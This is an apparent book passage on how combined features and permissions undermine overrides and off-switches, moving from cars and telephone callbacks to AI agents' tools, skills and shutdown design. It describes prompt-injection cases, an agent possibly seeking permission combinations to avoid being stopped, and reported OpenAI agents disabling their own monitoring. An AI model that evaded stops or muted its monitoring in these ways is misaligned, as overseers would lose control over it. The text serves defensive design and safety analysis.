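An override is itself a feature, so someone may trigger it when there is no emergency. Nhlabatsi and colleagues describe a car in which unlocking the doors after a crash has priority over keeping thieves out, so that rescuers can reach people. A thief can therefore unlock the doors by hitting the front bumper with a large hammer while the car waits at a junction.

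Reversing the priority would keep the thief out but could trap people after a real crash. Without any priority, the result would be unpredictable. The priority rule is sensible, but it depends on a signal that a thief can fake.

The mark for return calls has the same weakness: anyone can add it to a call, so telemarketers could use it to get past do-not-disturb. RFC 7090 therefore requires telephone providers to check the caller's identity against a list of genuine emergency centres and to remove the mark if there is no match. The call then continues as an ordinary one.

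This authentication relies on a list of emergency centres, which takes work to maintain because a provider may have had no contact with centres outside its own region. The check catches some calls falsely marked as emergencies, but if a genuine centre is missing from the list, its return call loses the mark and do-not-disturb may block it.

A car can't authenticate an impact, but it can check for other evidence of a crash. Suppose it has two crash sensors, each of which detects 99% of real crashes, independently of the other. If the car unlocks only when both sensors detect a crash, it is harder to fool, but it unlocks in only 0.99², or about 98%, of real crashes. If either sensor is enough, it unlocks in 99.99% of them, but a thief can get in by fooling either one.

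Narrowing the scope of an override also limits abuse. Under RFC 7090, a phone accepts marked calls only for a limited time after an emergency call, such as 30 minutes. This stops telephone providers from using the mark to get their own support calls through. The return call must use the same medium as the original, partly because a ringing phone could endanger a hostage who had silently sent a text message.

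Each limit excludes some genuine cases. An operator may need to call back after 40 minutes, when a 30-minute timer would already have run out. RFC 7090 is also unclear about when the timer starts, since one passage starts it at the end of the emergency call and another at the beginning. If it starts at the beginning, a 30-minute timer would run out during a 35-minute call and leave no time for a return call. If the car ignored impacts while standing still, the thief could not unlock it with a hammer, but it would also stay locked if a lorry hit it while it was stopped at a junction.

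Logging lets the override work and records who used it, so it doesn't block genuine calls. It can reveal a telemarketer who has repeatedly misused the mark, but it can't prevent the first call or recover what a thief took from a car. Someone has to read the log, and at Uber supervisors rarely looked at the videos of their test-car operators. A log of emergency calls also contains sensitive information, so its owner has to protect it.

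How strict the checks should be depends on which mistake does more harm. A needless stop usually does less harm than a late one, which is why people can press a machine's emergency stop without identifying themselves. Wrongly releasing the latch can restart a dangerous machine, so only an authorised person may release it. But where a needless stop could kill someone, as with a hospital ventilator, the stop may need a check too. The time this check takes counts towards the deadline for stopping.

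## How far the telephone record applies to AI agents

Using the record of telephone features to predict how AI agents will fail is an argument from analogy. It has three premises:

1. People assemble agents from parts that others built and checked separately.
2. Those parts share resources.
3. Nobody is responsible for what the parts must do together.

The argument is that the parts of an agent will interact, as telephone features did, and that some interactions will disable oversight, the means by which people observe, correct or stop a system. The second conclusion follows only if oversight depends on some of the same resources as those parts. The telephone met this condition because emergency calls used the same line and hook as three-way calling.

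### Shared files and a shared context

Agents' tools come from many places. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets anyone publish a "server", a program that offers one or more tools. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025.

Their program, SCAN-MCP, looks for dangerous flows between tools, such as when a tool that reads files passes private data to one that sends messages. Ordinary analysers trace how one function calls another, but these tools never call each other. The model or its user chooses their order while the agent is running, and information passes between them through files, shared settings or the conversation. SCAN-MCP therefore has a language model read each tool's code and list the tool's inputs and what it can affect. For every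 ordered pair of tools on a server, the language model then judges whether the first could supply input to the second or enable it. Fixed rules discard implausible chains and any with more than four tools.

SCAN-MCP reported 20 dangerous chains in a sample of 100 servers, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in an isolated environment. When they ran the last tool of each of those 19 chains alone, the harmful effect didn't occur. Each chain used tools from a single server, so even tools in the same project can interact. The first premise is therefore stronger than necessary, because the parts can have the same maker as long as each check covers only one of them.

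Other researchers have built analysers for similar reasons. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that general-purpose analysers often don't identify which parts of an MCP server an agent can reach. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes a program that sorts the tools on public servers by risky capability, then runs them to confirm that they could serve as links in a chain.

An agent's tools can also interact through something telephones didn't have, the model's "context". This is a running text of the task, the instructions and the results of earlier tool calls, which the model reads at each step. Doshi, Hong and colleagues point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) that one tool's output can therefore influence all the reasoning that follows. Two telephone features could interact only if both used the same line, signal or record, but an agent's tools usually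 share at least the context.

### Responsibility for the combination

MCP leaves most security to each server, including limits on how tools may affect one another, and a server's maker cannot see the other servers an agent uses. Skill publishers are in a similar position. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies risks that arise only when someone installs two skills together, and notes that there is "no one vendor patch to coordinate" for them.

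The third premise is still weaker for agents than for telephones. A call could cross the networks of several competing companies, none of which controlled the whole path. A company that runs an agent can usually choose the agent's tools, instructions and the program that connects them, so it can take responsibility for the combination even if no toolmaker does. But it has to assign that responsibility to someone. In the overnight example, the administrator and the manager worked for the same company, and neither wrote the joint requirement.

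### Skills that pass alone and fail together

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether skills that are harmless alone can be harmful together. It begins with a theorem that describes a skill by its capabilities, such as reading a file or sending a message, and considers every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences, since the agent can use either one alone or both in either order. Two such skills with no capability in common together allow 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences. Only eight of these use a single skill, so checking each skill separately misses the other 56.

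Under the theorem, if every sequence that a pair of skills allows is safe, each skill is safe, because its own sequences are among the pair's. The converse is false, since two safe skills can form an unsafe pair, as Spera's counterexample also shows. Like Spera's model, the theorem assumes that adding a part never removes a possibility, so it can't represent a component that blocks unsafe restarts.

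The researchers collected 4,000 public skills and defined eight harmful behaviours, such as stealing login details or destroying files. For each behaviour, they chose 70 pairs of skills that together had the necessary capabilities, 560 pairs in total. They ran the pairs in an isolated environment and counted a success only if the harmful effect occurred there.

Three security scanners, which examine one skill at a time, each passed about 98% of the skills. The researchers then gave an agent both skills in a pair and a prompt that helped connect them. The unmodified pairs caused the harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. After the researchers rewrote skills to make the harm more likely, the scanners still passed 92% to 97% of them.

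The rate also depended on how the researchers chose the pairs. The next figures come from trials in which the prompt described only a harmless task.

| Method of choosing pairs of unmodified skills | Trials that caused the harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| By similarity to the harmful behaviour | 7.1% |
| By the capabilities that the behaviour requires | 17.0% |

The random pairs are the best guide to accidents, since people don't normally install skills to complete a harmful set. The 17.0% figure is closer to what someone searching for dangerous pairs could expect.

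Wang and colleagues estimated how common risky pairs are in one registry, ClawHub. They labelled 1,520 skills with up to eight capabilities each and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

That figure overstates the danger because the program assigned labels by searching for certain words and code, so it could treat "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill used keys. A human reviewer judged 200 of the flagged combinations, and the results imply that about 18.2% of all flagged combinations were real risks (margin of error 11% to 27%). If the same share applies to pairs, about 4% of them are risky (0.2225 × 0.182 ≈ 0.04). The reviewer saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, which may have influenced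 the result.

These rates can't be compared with Griffeth's finding that 71% of pairs of telephone features interacted, because Griffeth counted every interaction that engineers had described, harmful or not. Also, some failures that follow the installation of a skill aren't interactions. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) traces some failures to a poor fit between a skill and the task or the agent's environment, which can happen with a single skill.

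### Interactions that reach oversight

There is less evidence for the second conclusion. None of the eight behaviours in Zhou and colleagues' experiments is the loss of an off-switch, and most of the pairs that Wang and colleagues flagged involve data leaving the system.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, come closer by testing whether advice from one skill could affect a later decision to authorise an action. Adding context that described a request without approving it, such as a remark that it "appears documented", raised the share of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. This shows that one skill's ordinary output can weaken a later check, but AI models made these decisions, so the result doesn't show how human approvers would respond.

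Tools for safety work can have gaps too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to AI-assisted tools that carry out hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies are possible failures rather than actual incidents. They include a call to the model that nobody logs and a report that is e-mailed while errors remain unresolved.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported two cases in October 2026 in which agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The overnight agent's failure was similar in one respect, since the agent applied an ordinary instruction to a situation the manager hadn't considered. Oversight of agents can clearly fail in this way, but there is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

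### Parts without specifications

To identify a feature interaction, someone must be able to tell whether each feature meets its requirement alone. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that machine-learned parts lack the specifications needed to judge this. A tax program's result is either right or wrong for a given set of figures. But people use machine learning to caption photographs because they can't write down what makes a caption correct, and they expect some bad captions. In the formula for feature interaction, a learned F₁ therefore has no precise φ₁ to satisfy. If a combination fails, it may be impossible to tell whether its parts interacted or one of them made an ordinary mistake.

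Improving one part of a system can also make the whole system worse. Kästner and colleagues describe an image-captioning system with three learned components. It captioned a picture of a toy bear on a keyboard "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When researchers corrected the first component's list of objects, the new caption included a person who wasn't in the picture. An update that makes one part of an agent more accurate could likewise cause a failure elsewhere.

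Plain-language instructions have a similar problem. Each instruction changes what an agent does, as a feature would, but often nobody has stated exactly when it applies. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills. One recommends a particular add-on library for editing, and the other tells the agent to use only standard libraries for auditing. They conflict only if the agent applies both to the same step.

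In a controlled test, an agent solved 82.3% of programming tasks when it had one skill, but 63.1% when it had several skills whose instructions contradicted, competed with and repeated one another. In another test with four skills, increasing the number of instructions from 20 to 140 reduced the success rate from 70.6% to 27.9%. These agents failed to complete tasks and didn't necessarily do anything dangerous. But "never restart a job that a person has stopped" would also be one instruction among many, so an agent might fail to follow it too.

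Finding the conflicts is also difficult. In a sample of 300 pairs of instructions, 60 were incompatible. A quick filter missed 24 of them. Comparing every pair missed five but raised 24 false alarms. A compromise between the two methods missed ten and raised nine false alarms.

Kästner and colleagues still think the research on feature interactions is useful. Ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either, and engineers have learned to prepare for interactions they can't predict. They may isolate components from one another, or choose a safe default, such as the lowest target speed that any component of a self-driving car outputs.

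The lack of specifications also matters less for an off-switch than for a caption, because a reviewer can write a requirement for the whole system without specifying what the model should do in every other situation. One such requirement is that a job stopped by an engineer stays stopped until an authorised person restarts it.

### Hazard analysis of an agent's tools

Kang and Kästner later worked with Doshi and colleagues on a method for writing such requirements. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering technique for finding hazards that arise from how the parts of a system interact, even when no part is broken.

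Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, using tools that list events, change events and send e-mails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and notifies the user's colleagues, but its e-mail reveals the appointment. This happens even though every tool works correctly and no attacker is involved.

The analysis starts from the people whom the agent affects:

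1. List them. Here they are the user and the other people invited to events.
2. Ask what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Work out which actions could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an e-mail.
5. Write a requirement that prevents it, then translate the requirement into a rule that a program can check.

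This produces two rules for the calendar agent. An e-mail must not contain information that must be kept from its recipient, and after each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one e-mail to each attendee. The first rule restricts the flow of data, and the second requires actions in a certain order. Doshi and colleagues propose that a program outside the agent check every tool call before it takes effect, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to follow the rules.

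Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the system, using an analyser called Alloy to explore every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result applies only to the model, because they hadn't yet built the program that would enforce the rules. The method also depends on accurate labels for private data and trustworthy descriptions of the tools. They recommend it for agents with narrow tasks, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do almost anything.

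For the overnight jobs, the same steps would produce the requirement that a stopped job stays stopped. The engineer values being able to stop a job, and the loss is that it starts again. An analyst could write this requirement in January, when the agent first gets the right to restart jobs, without predicting the instruction the manager adds in June.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Telephone features follow fixed rules, so the same features in the same situation usually produce the same result. An agent plans its steps and may choose differently next time. Xie and colleagues account for this by dividing the risk of a sequence of skills into two factors:

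r = a × q

Here a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence, and q is the probability of harm if it does. Suppose a is 10% and q is 50%, so the probability of harm on each task, r = aq, is 5%. If the tasks are independent, ten test runs have about a 60% chance of showing no harm (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Over 50 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful result is about 92%. A combination of permissions that shows no harm in a short test may therefore cause harm in ordinary use.

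An agent's choices can also prevent harm. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same pairs of skills and asked each to download and run a script. One model tried to do both in all nine trials, another refused every time, and the third tried only to download the script in eight trials and refused once.

They then gave six other models the same request with different skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with a risky pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that skills determine what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it. The request in these trials was explicit, but in most telephone interactions, and in the overnight example, nobody asks for the harmful result. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could still restart a job because restarting jobs is its normal work.

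New tools also appear much faster than telephone features did. The 4,000 skills in Zhou and colleagues' collection make almost eight million pairs, too many for people to review. But an agent that already has 20 skills gains only 20 new pairs when someone adds another. Wang and colleagues' program took less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed. The pace of change is a bigger problem for published statistics, which describe a collection of tools as it was on the day researchers copied it.

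Unlike a telephone feature, an agent might combine permissions on purpose. With telephones, people did this, like the teenager who used call forwarding to get around call screening. If a stop would interrupt its goal, an agent could look for a combination that prevents the stop, and the rarity of such combinations would then offer little protection. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, choosing pairs for their capabilities raised the rate of harm from 3.1% to 17.0%. The researchers chose those pairs, but a capable agent might be able to do so too.

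### What a structural check can guarantee

One reply to these objections is to check what an agent's permissions make possible instead of predicting what the agent will choose. If no sequence of permitted actions can undo a stop, then q is zero for that result and the value of a doesn't matter. The agent can't undo the stop, whether by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or on purpose. Computing the closure of the agent's permissions is one such check. It requires no specification of the model's behaviour, so it applies equally to an agent that follows fixed rules and one that plans.

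The reply fails if the check is wrong about what is possible. When Wang and colleagues compared their program's labels for a sample of 50 skills with a language model's, the two agreed on the ability to read files barely more often than they would have by chance. Zha and colleagues' program couldn't analyse about 11% of the tools it found, and it didn't look for chains across different servers. Its filters also removed real problems. In the sample of 100 servers, the researchers confirmed 124 of the 150 reports it made with the filters and 168 of the 519 it made without them. A clean result from such a program is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that no dangerous combination exists.

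The agent may also be able to change the conditions that the check relies on. If it can write and run its own programs, it isn't limited to its current tools, so the check has to cover everything that the agent's accounts and network connections allow. The check also has to cover what people might do for the agent, since an agent without the right to restart a job might persuade an engineer to restart it.

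Even an accurate check may not make an agent safe, because many agents need a risky combination of permissions to do their work. The combination of reading files and sending data over the network appeared in 72% of the pairs Wang and colleagues flagged, yet an agent that e-mails summaries of documents needs both. If a company accepts the combination, the check can only show that harm is possible. Safety then depends again on the agent's choices, or on a narrower rule about which files it may read and where it may send them.

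A limit on actions also doesn't cover omissions. An agent that notices a fault can leave it out of its report without using any permission, so a review of its permissions won't reveal the risk. Doshi and colleagues' second rule, which requires an e-mail after every change to an event, suits this problem better because a separate program can detect that the e-mail is missing. But such a rule works only if something other than the agent records the event that should have been reported.

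## Designing agent permissions and off-switches

A company that runs agents has to give them some permissions, so it can't avoid combinations. But it can grant permissions in a way that makes bad combinations easier to notice, and build an off-switch that still works when the company misses one. The failures in telephones, machines and software suggest several rules for doing this. Each takes time or money, or causes inconvenience, so a company may reasonably skip some for an agent that can do little harm.

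### Granting permissions

The administrator and the manager in the overnight example each checked one request. If the company had checked all the agent's grants again in June, the right to restart jobs and the new instruction would have been on the same list. Computing the closure checks the whole set quickly, and the check can be even faster when someone adds a rule. Spera shows that if the agent can't reach all of the new rule's premises, the closure stays the same, and confirming this takes about one step per premise. A provisional patent covers Spera's methods, so a company may need legal advice before using them.

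The larger burden is keeping the lists of grants and rules up to date. There is also a risk that the rules will be incomplete and that passing the check will make people overconfident. But an approver who sees all the grants is still more likely to notice a conflict than one who sees a single form.

The check also needs a written requirement, with one named person who owns it and can refuse any change that affects it. The requirement should state who can stop the agent, how quickly it must stop, what must stop with it, who can restart it, and what people must be able to see while the agent is running. On the platforms around Piper Alpha, each manager left the decision to shut down to someone else. Having an owner slows down approvals, and the owner may end up just signing forms. Occasional refusals or requests for changes are one sign that the owner is still reviewing what they sign.

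An agent should have no right to delete its own logs, mute alerts about itself or change its stop state. It also shouldn't be able to pass such rights on, because an agent that can create a helper with the right to mute alerts has that right in practice. Telling the agent not to use a right isn't enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The company deploying the agent therefore has to remove the right from the agent's account.

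This means people must do some tedious work themselves, such as tuning alerts. If they neglect it, false alarms may become so common that everyone ignores them. A company could let a separate maintenance agent tune the alerts, as long as a person controls the alerts about the maintenance agent.

Permissions should be written in a language simple enough for a program to analyse, such as a list of tools with limits on their inputs. The main objection is that a simple language leads to broader grants. If an administrator can't write "restart jobs that crashed, but not jobs that a person stopped", the agent may get the right to restart every job. The company can instead put the condition into the restart tool, where programmers can test it, but the analysis of permissions will then be correct only if the tool works as described.

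Grants should also expire. If the overnight agent's right to restart jobs had lasted 90 days, someone would have had to renew it in July, after the manager had added the instruction and before the engineer needed the stop. When there are too many renewals, people approve them without thinking. A company with 50 agents that have 20 grants each would face about 4,000 renewals a year. Renewing all of an agent's grants together reduces this to 200 reviews, each covering the whole set. The right to stop an agent and accounts reserved for emergencies shouldn't expire this way.

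### Building the switch

A stop command shouldn't depend on the system it stops. If it travels through the agent's own message queue, a fault that blocks the queue also blocks the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate, central system that tracks every job that produces model output on the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room goes down.

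The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. A central switch also needs strong protection, because an intruder who gains control of it can stop everything at once.

The latch needs storage that restart, restore and update programs can't change, because restoring a backup that includes the latch can undo a stop. But a false alarm at midnight may then keep an agent down until morning, so several people should be able to clear the latch. If only one person can, staff may start sharing that person's password.

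The stop must also cover everything the agent has started. An agent can leave behind scheduled tasks, other agents, and requests waiting in another program's queue. Halting a model's output may not end a script the model started earlier, because the script may not need the model to keep running. One solution is to label every task with the agent that started it and refuse to run tasks without a label. A stop can then apply to every task with that agent's label. This takes work in every connected service, and another company's service may ignore the labels. Stopping everything with the agent's label can also end useful tasks unrelated to the problem.

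Withdrawing the agent's credentials is a backup, because even an unlabelled task usually needs a valid access token to act on another system. But withdrawal may not take effect immediately, because many services check a token's digital signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued it. Others ask the issuer whether the token is still valid, then store the answer and reuse it for a while.

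Suppose an agent is sending ten wrong messages a second when an engineer withdraws its token.

| How the message service checks the token | Longest delay | Wrong messages sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the expiry time of a one-hour token | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| It asks the issuer and caches the answer for five minutes | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| It asks the issuer about every message | Almost none | Very few |

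The company could also use tokens that last only five minutes. It must then withdraw the agent's right to obtain new ones, or the agent will replace each token as it expires. It must also close open connections, because some services check a token only when a connection begins.

Short-lived tokens let permissions be withdrawn faster, but they make agents depend more on the issuer. If the issuer fails for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access. The stop command shouldn't need a token from the same issuer, or the failure could also prevent an engineer from stopping whatever is still running.

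Finally, the company should practise stopping the agent at different times of day, with all its usual features switched on. An afternoon test would have missed the overnight agent's restarts. Some drills should begin with a simulated fault instead of an order to press the button, so that they also test whether people notice the fault and decide to stop the agent. Drills interrupt real work, so a company may prefer to use a test copy of the system. But the drill needs to include all the real agent's permissions, and the copy may lack some of them.

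### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Suppose an agent controls the heating and vents of a greenhouse. If someone stops it on a hot day while the vents are closed, the plants may die. The designer should decide in advance what state is safe and how the greenhouse will reach it without the agent. Here, an ordinary thermostat can take over.

Other systems need a short time to finish or reverse what they are doing. For an agent that moves customer records between databases, a stop could proceed as follows:

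1. The switch immediately blocks all new tasks.
2. A small, fixed program finishes or reverses the current transfer.
3. After 30 seconds, the switch ends everything that is still running and withdraws the remaining credentials.

The agent shouldn't do the clean-up itself, because its poor judgement may be the reason for the stop. The clean-up program needs its own credentials, limited to that work, so that the company can withdraw the agent's credentials at once. The switch must enforce the 30-second limit, since a stuck clean-up program may not end itself. People also need a way to skip the clean-up when continuing would do more harm than a broken transfer.

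Making abrupt stops harmless is better still. If the system records each step of a transfer before carrying it out, someone can later use the record to complete or reverse the transfer. This takes more programming and doesn't work for every action, since nobody can take back an e-mail that a customer has read.

The same considerations determine what should happen if the switch fails. Stopping by default suits a research job that someone can run again the next day. In the greenhouse, stopping would be safe only if the thermostat worked.

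### The Rule of Two, Progent and CaMeL

Three published schemes limit what agents can do, mainly to prevent harm from "prompt injection", in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an e-mail.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
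- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data, and write to new recipients must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, a spam e-mail tells an agent to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or needs approval to write to new recipients.

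In the terms used for closures, the three properties form a minimal unsafe set. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. However, an agent may save notes from a web page and read them in a later session, and those notes should still count as untrustworthy.

Meta gives no test results. It warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people may approve requests without reading them.

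*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against a policy. The policy's rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its inputs, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes a policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The language model therefore proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver then compares A(P), the set of calls that the current policy allows, with A(P′), the set that the new policy would allow. If

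A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing extra, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. If a planted instruction leads the language model to add a rule for forwarding the inbox, the solver detects the extra permission, and the approver can refuse it.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks include handling e-mail, bank accounts and travel bookings.

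| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, automatic approval reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent maintained the agents' success at their ordinary tasks on both sets. In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to represent a careless user, so the results show that the language model usually wrote good policies, but they don't test the protection from refusing an expansion. Refusing every expansion did slightly better than accepting them all. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so asking a person about them might not take much time.

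*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls and depending on correct policies. It also warns that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the limits. The approval step prevents this only if the approver recognises the danger.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, which separates an agent's planning from its reading. One language model writes a plan based on the user's request. Another reads untrusted text but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An e-mail can therefore supply an address, but it can't add a step to the plan. If the address comes from an untrusted source, the policy can also stop the agent from sending private data there.

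*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing comparably on the tasks. Shi and colleagues are less positive, noting that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects the agent's usefulness. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features still make the plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language with limits on loops.

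None of the three schemes would have protected the engineer's stop in the overnight example, because they guard against hostile text and the example contained none. The agent reads the company's own job records and can access and change a sensitive system. It therefore has only properties B and C, which the Rule of Two allows without supervision. Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted, and that request would include the manager's instruction to restart stopped jobs.

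Progent could still help protect oversight. A company can add fixed rules that later updates can't override, such as a ban on muting alerts, and can set a rule to end the agent's run if it attempts a forbidden call. But Progent's conditions test the inputs of a call, so a fixed rule can't look up whether a person has stopped a job. And because Progent treats removing permissions as safe, an update could, without anyone's approval, block the tool that an agent uses to report faults. CaMeL's policies could guard tools that affect alerts or stops if someone wrote them for that purpose. The Rule of Two sometimes requires supervision, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a stop would work.

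### The AI Act and OpenAI's planned safety cases

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This covers most of a shutdown channel. But unlike the machinery rules, Article 14 doesn't require the system to stay stopped until someone releases it. It also sets no deadline for stopping.

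These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcement were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education
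- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

Machinery will follow a separate route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial commentary, explains that the Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules.

A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, and it concerned quality management, so providers have none to follow for the stop function. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk categories, as one that only restarts data jobs normally would. Its company would then have to decide for itself how people can stop it.

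According to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI intends to tighten the rules for its own systems by requiring a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminating any that fall short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases in general as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company treats them as a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

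Such a rule puts the burden of showing that monitoring works on the people who run a workload. Its value will depend partly on how broad the categories are, because two workloads in the same category may have different permissions, and only one may be able to mute its alerts. Automatic termination also needs a safe way to stop each workload.

### Reviewing an office agent with six permissions

A reviewer can apply the rules in seven steps:

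1. List everything the agent may do, including through instructions, tools and other agents.
2. Write the requirement for stopping and observing it, with a deadline and a named owner.
3. List what each of the five links in the shutdown channel depends on.
4. For each permission, write down which of these things the agent could change, alone or with another permission.
5. Compute the closure and list the minimal unsafe sets.
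6. Remove or narrow a permission, or change what the shutdown channel depends on. Then compute the closure again.
7. Hold a drill with everything switched on, and set a date for the grants to expire.

Suppose a small architecture firm has an office agent with six permissions. It can read incoming mail, send mail, create mail filters, edit the duty rota, schedule tasks and close unused accounts. The office manager is responsible for ensuring that staff can stop the agent within 20 minutes of a fault and that it stays stopped until the manager releases it.

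A monitoring program texts the person on duty when it detects a fault. If nobody replies within ten minutes, it e-mails the office manager. Either person can stop the agent by signing in to an account reserved for emergencies. The stop sets a latch that prevents the agent from starting, but scheduled tasks run separately and don't check the latch.

The reviewer finds four minimal unsafe sets:

| Permissions | What could happen |
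|---|---|
| Close unused accounts | The agent closes the emergency account, so nobody can send the stop command |
| Create mail filters, edit the duty rota | The text goes to someone on holiday, and a filter hides the e-mail from the manager |
| Schedule tasks, send mail | Scheduled messages continue to go out after a stop |
| Read incoming mail, send mail | A planted instruction makes the agent send private mail to an outsider |

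The reviewer could have rejected the first permission on its own, but each of the other three problems requires two permissions. Applying Meta's Rule of Two would also identify a problem, since the agent has all three of the properties the rule covers. But requiring a person to approve each action might not reveal the conflict between the filters and the rota, because someone could approve a sensible filter on Monday and a sensible rota change on Thursday.

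The firm makes four changes. The agent may now close only accounts on a list that excludes the emergency account. The monitoring program texts the manager instead of e-mailing. The scheduler checks the latch before every task. A person must approve any message to an outside address. The approvals take up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and after a stop, someone has to send the clients' meeting reminders by hand.

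With these changes, the six permissions can no longer produce any of the four results, alone or in combination. A mistake in the rota can still delay a stop, and so can a longer wait for a reply. If the monitoring program takes 2 minutes to detect a fault and waits 10 minutes for a reply, and the manager then takes 3 minutes to decide and the stop takes 1 minute, the total is 16 minutes, which is within the limit. If the firm later increased the wait to 15 minutes, the total would be 21 minutes, which is over the limit.

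The review depends on what the reviewer knows. Someone who assumed that the scheduler already checked the latch would have missed the third set. A drill could reveal that mistake if a colleague stopped the agent at 6.55 a.m., five minutes before a message was due to go out.
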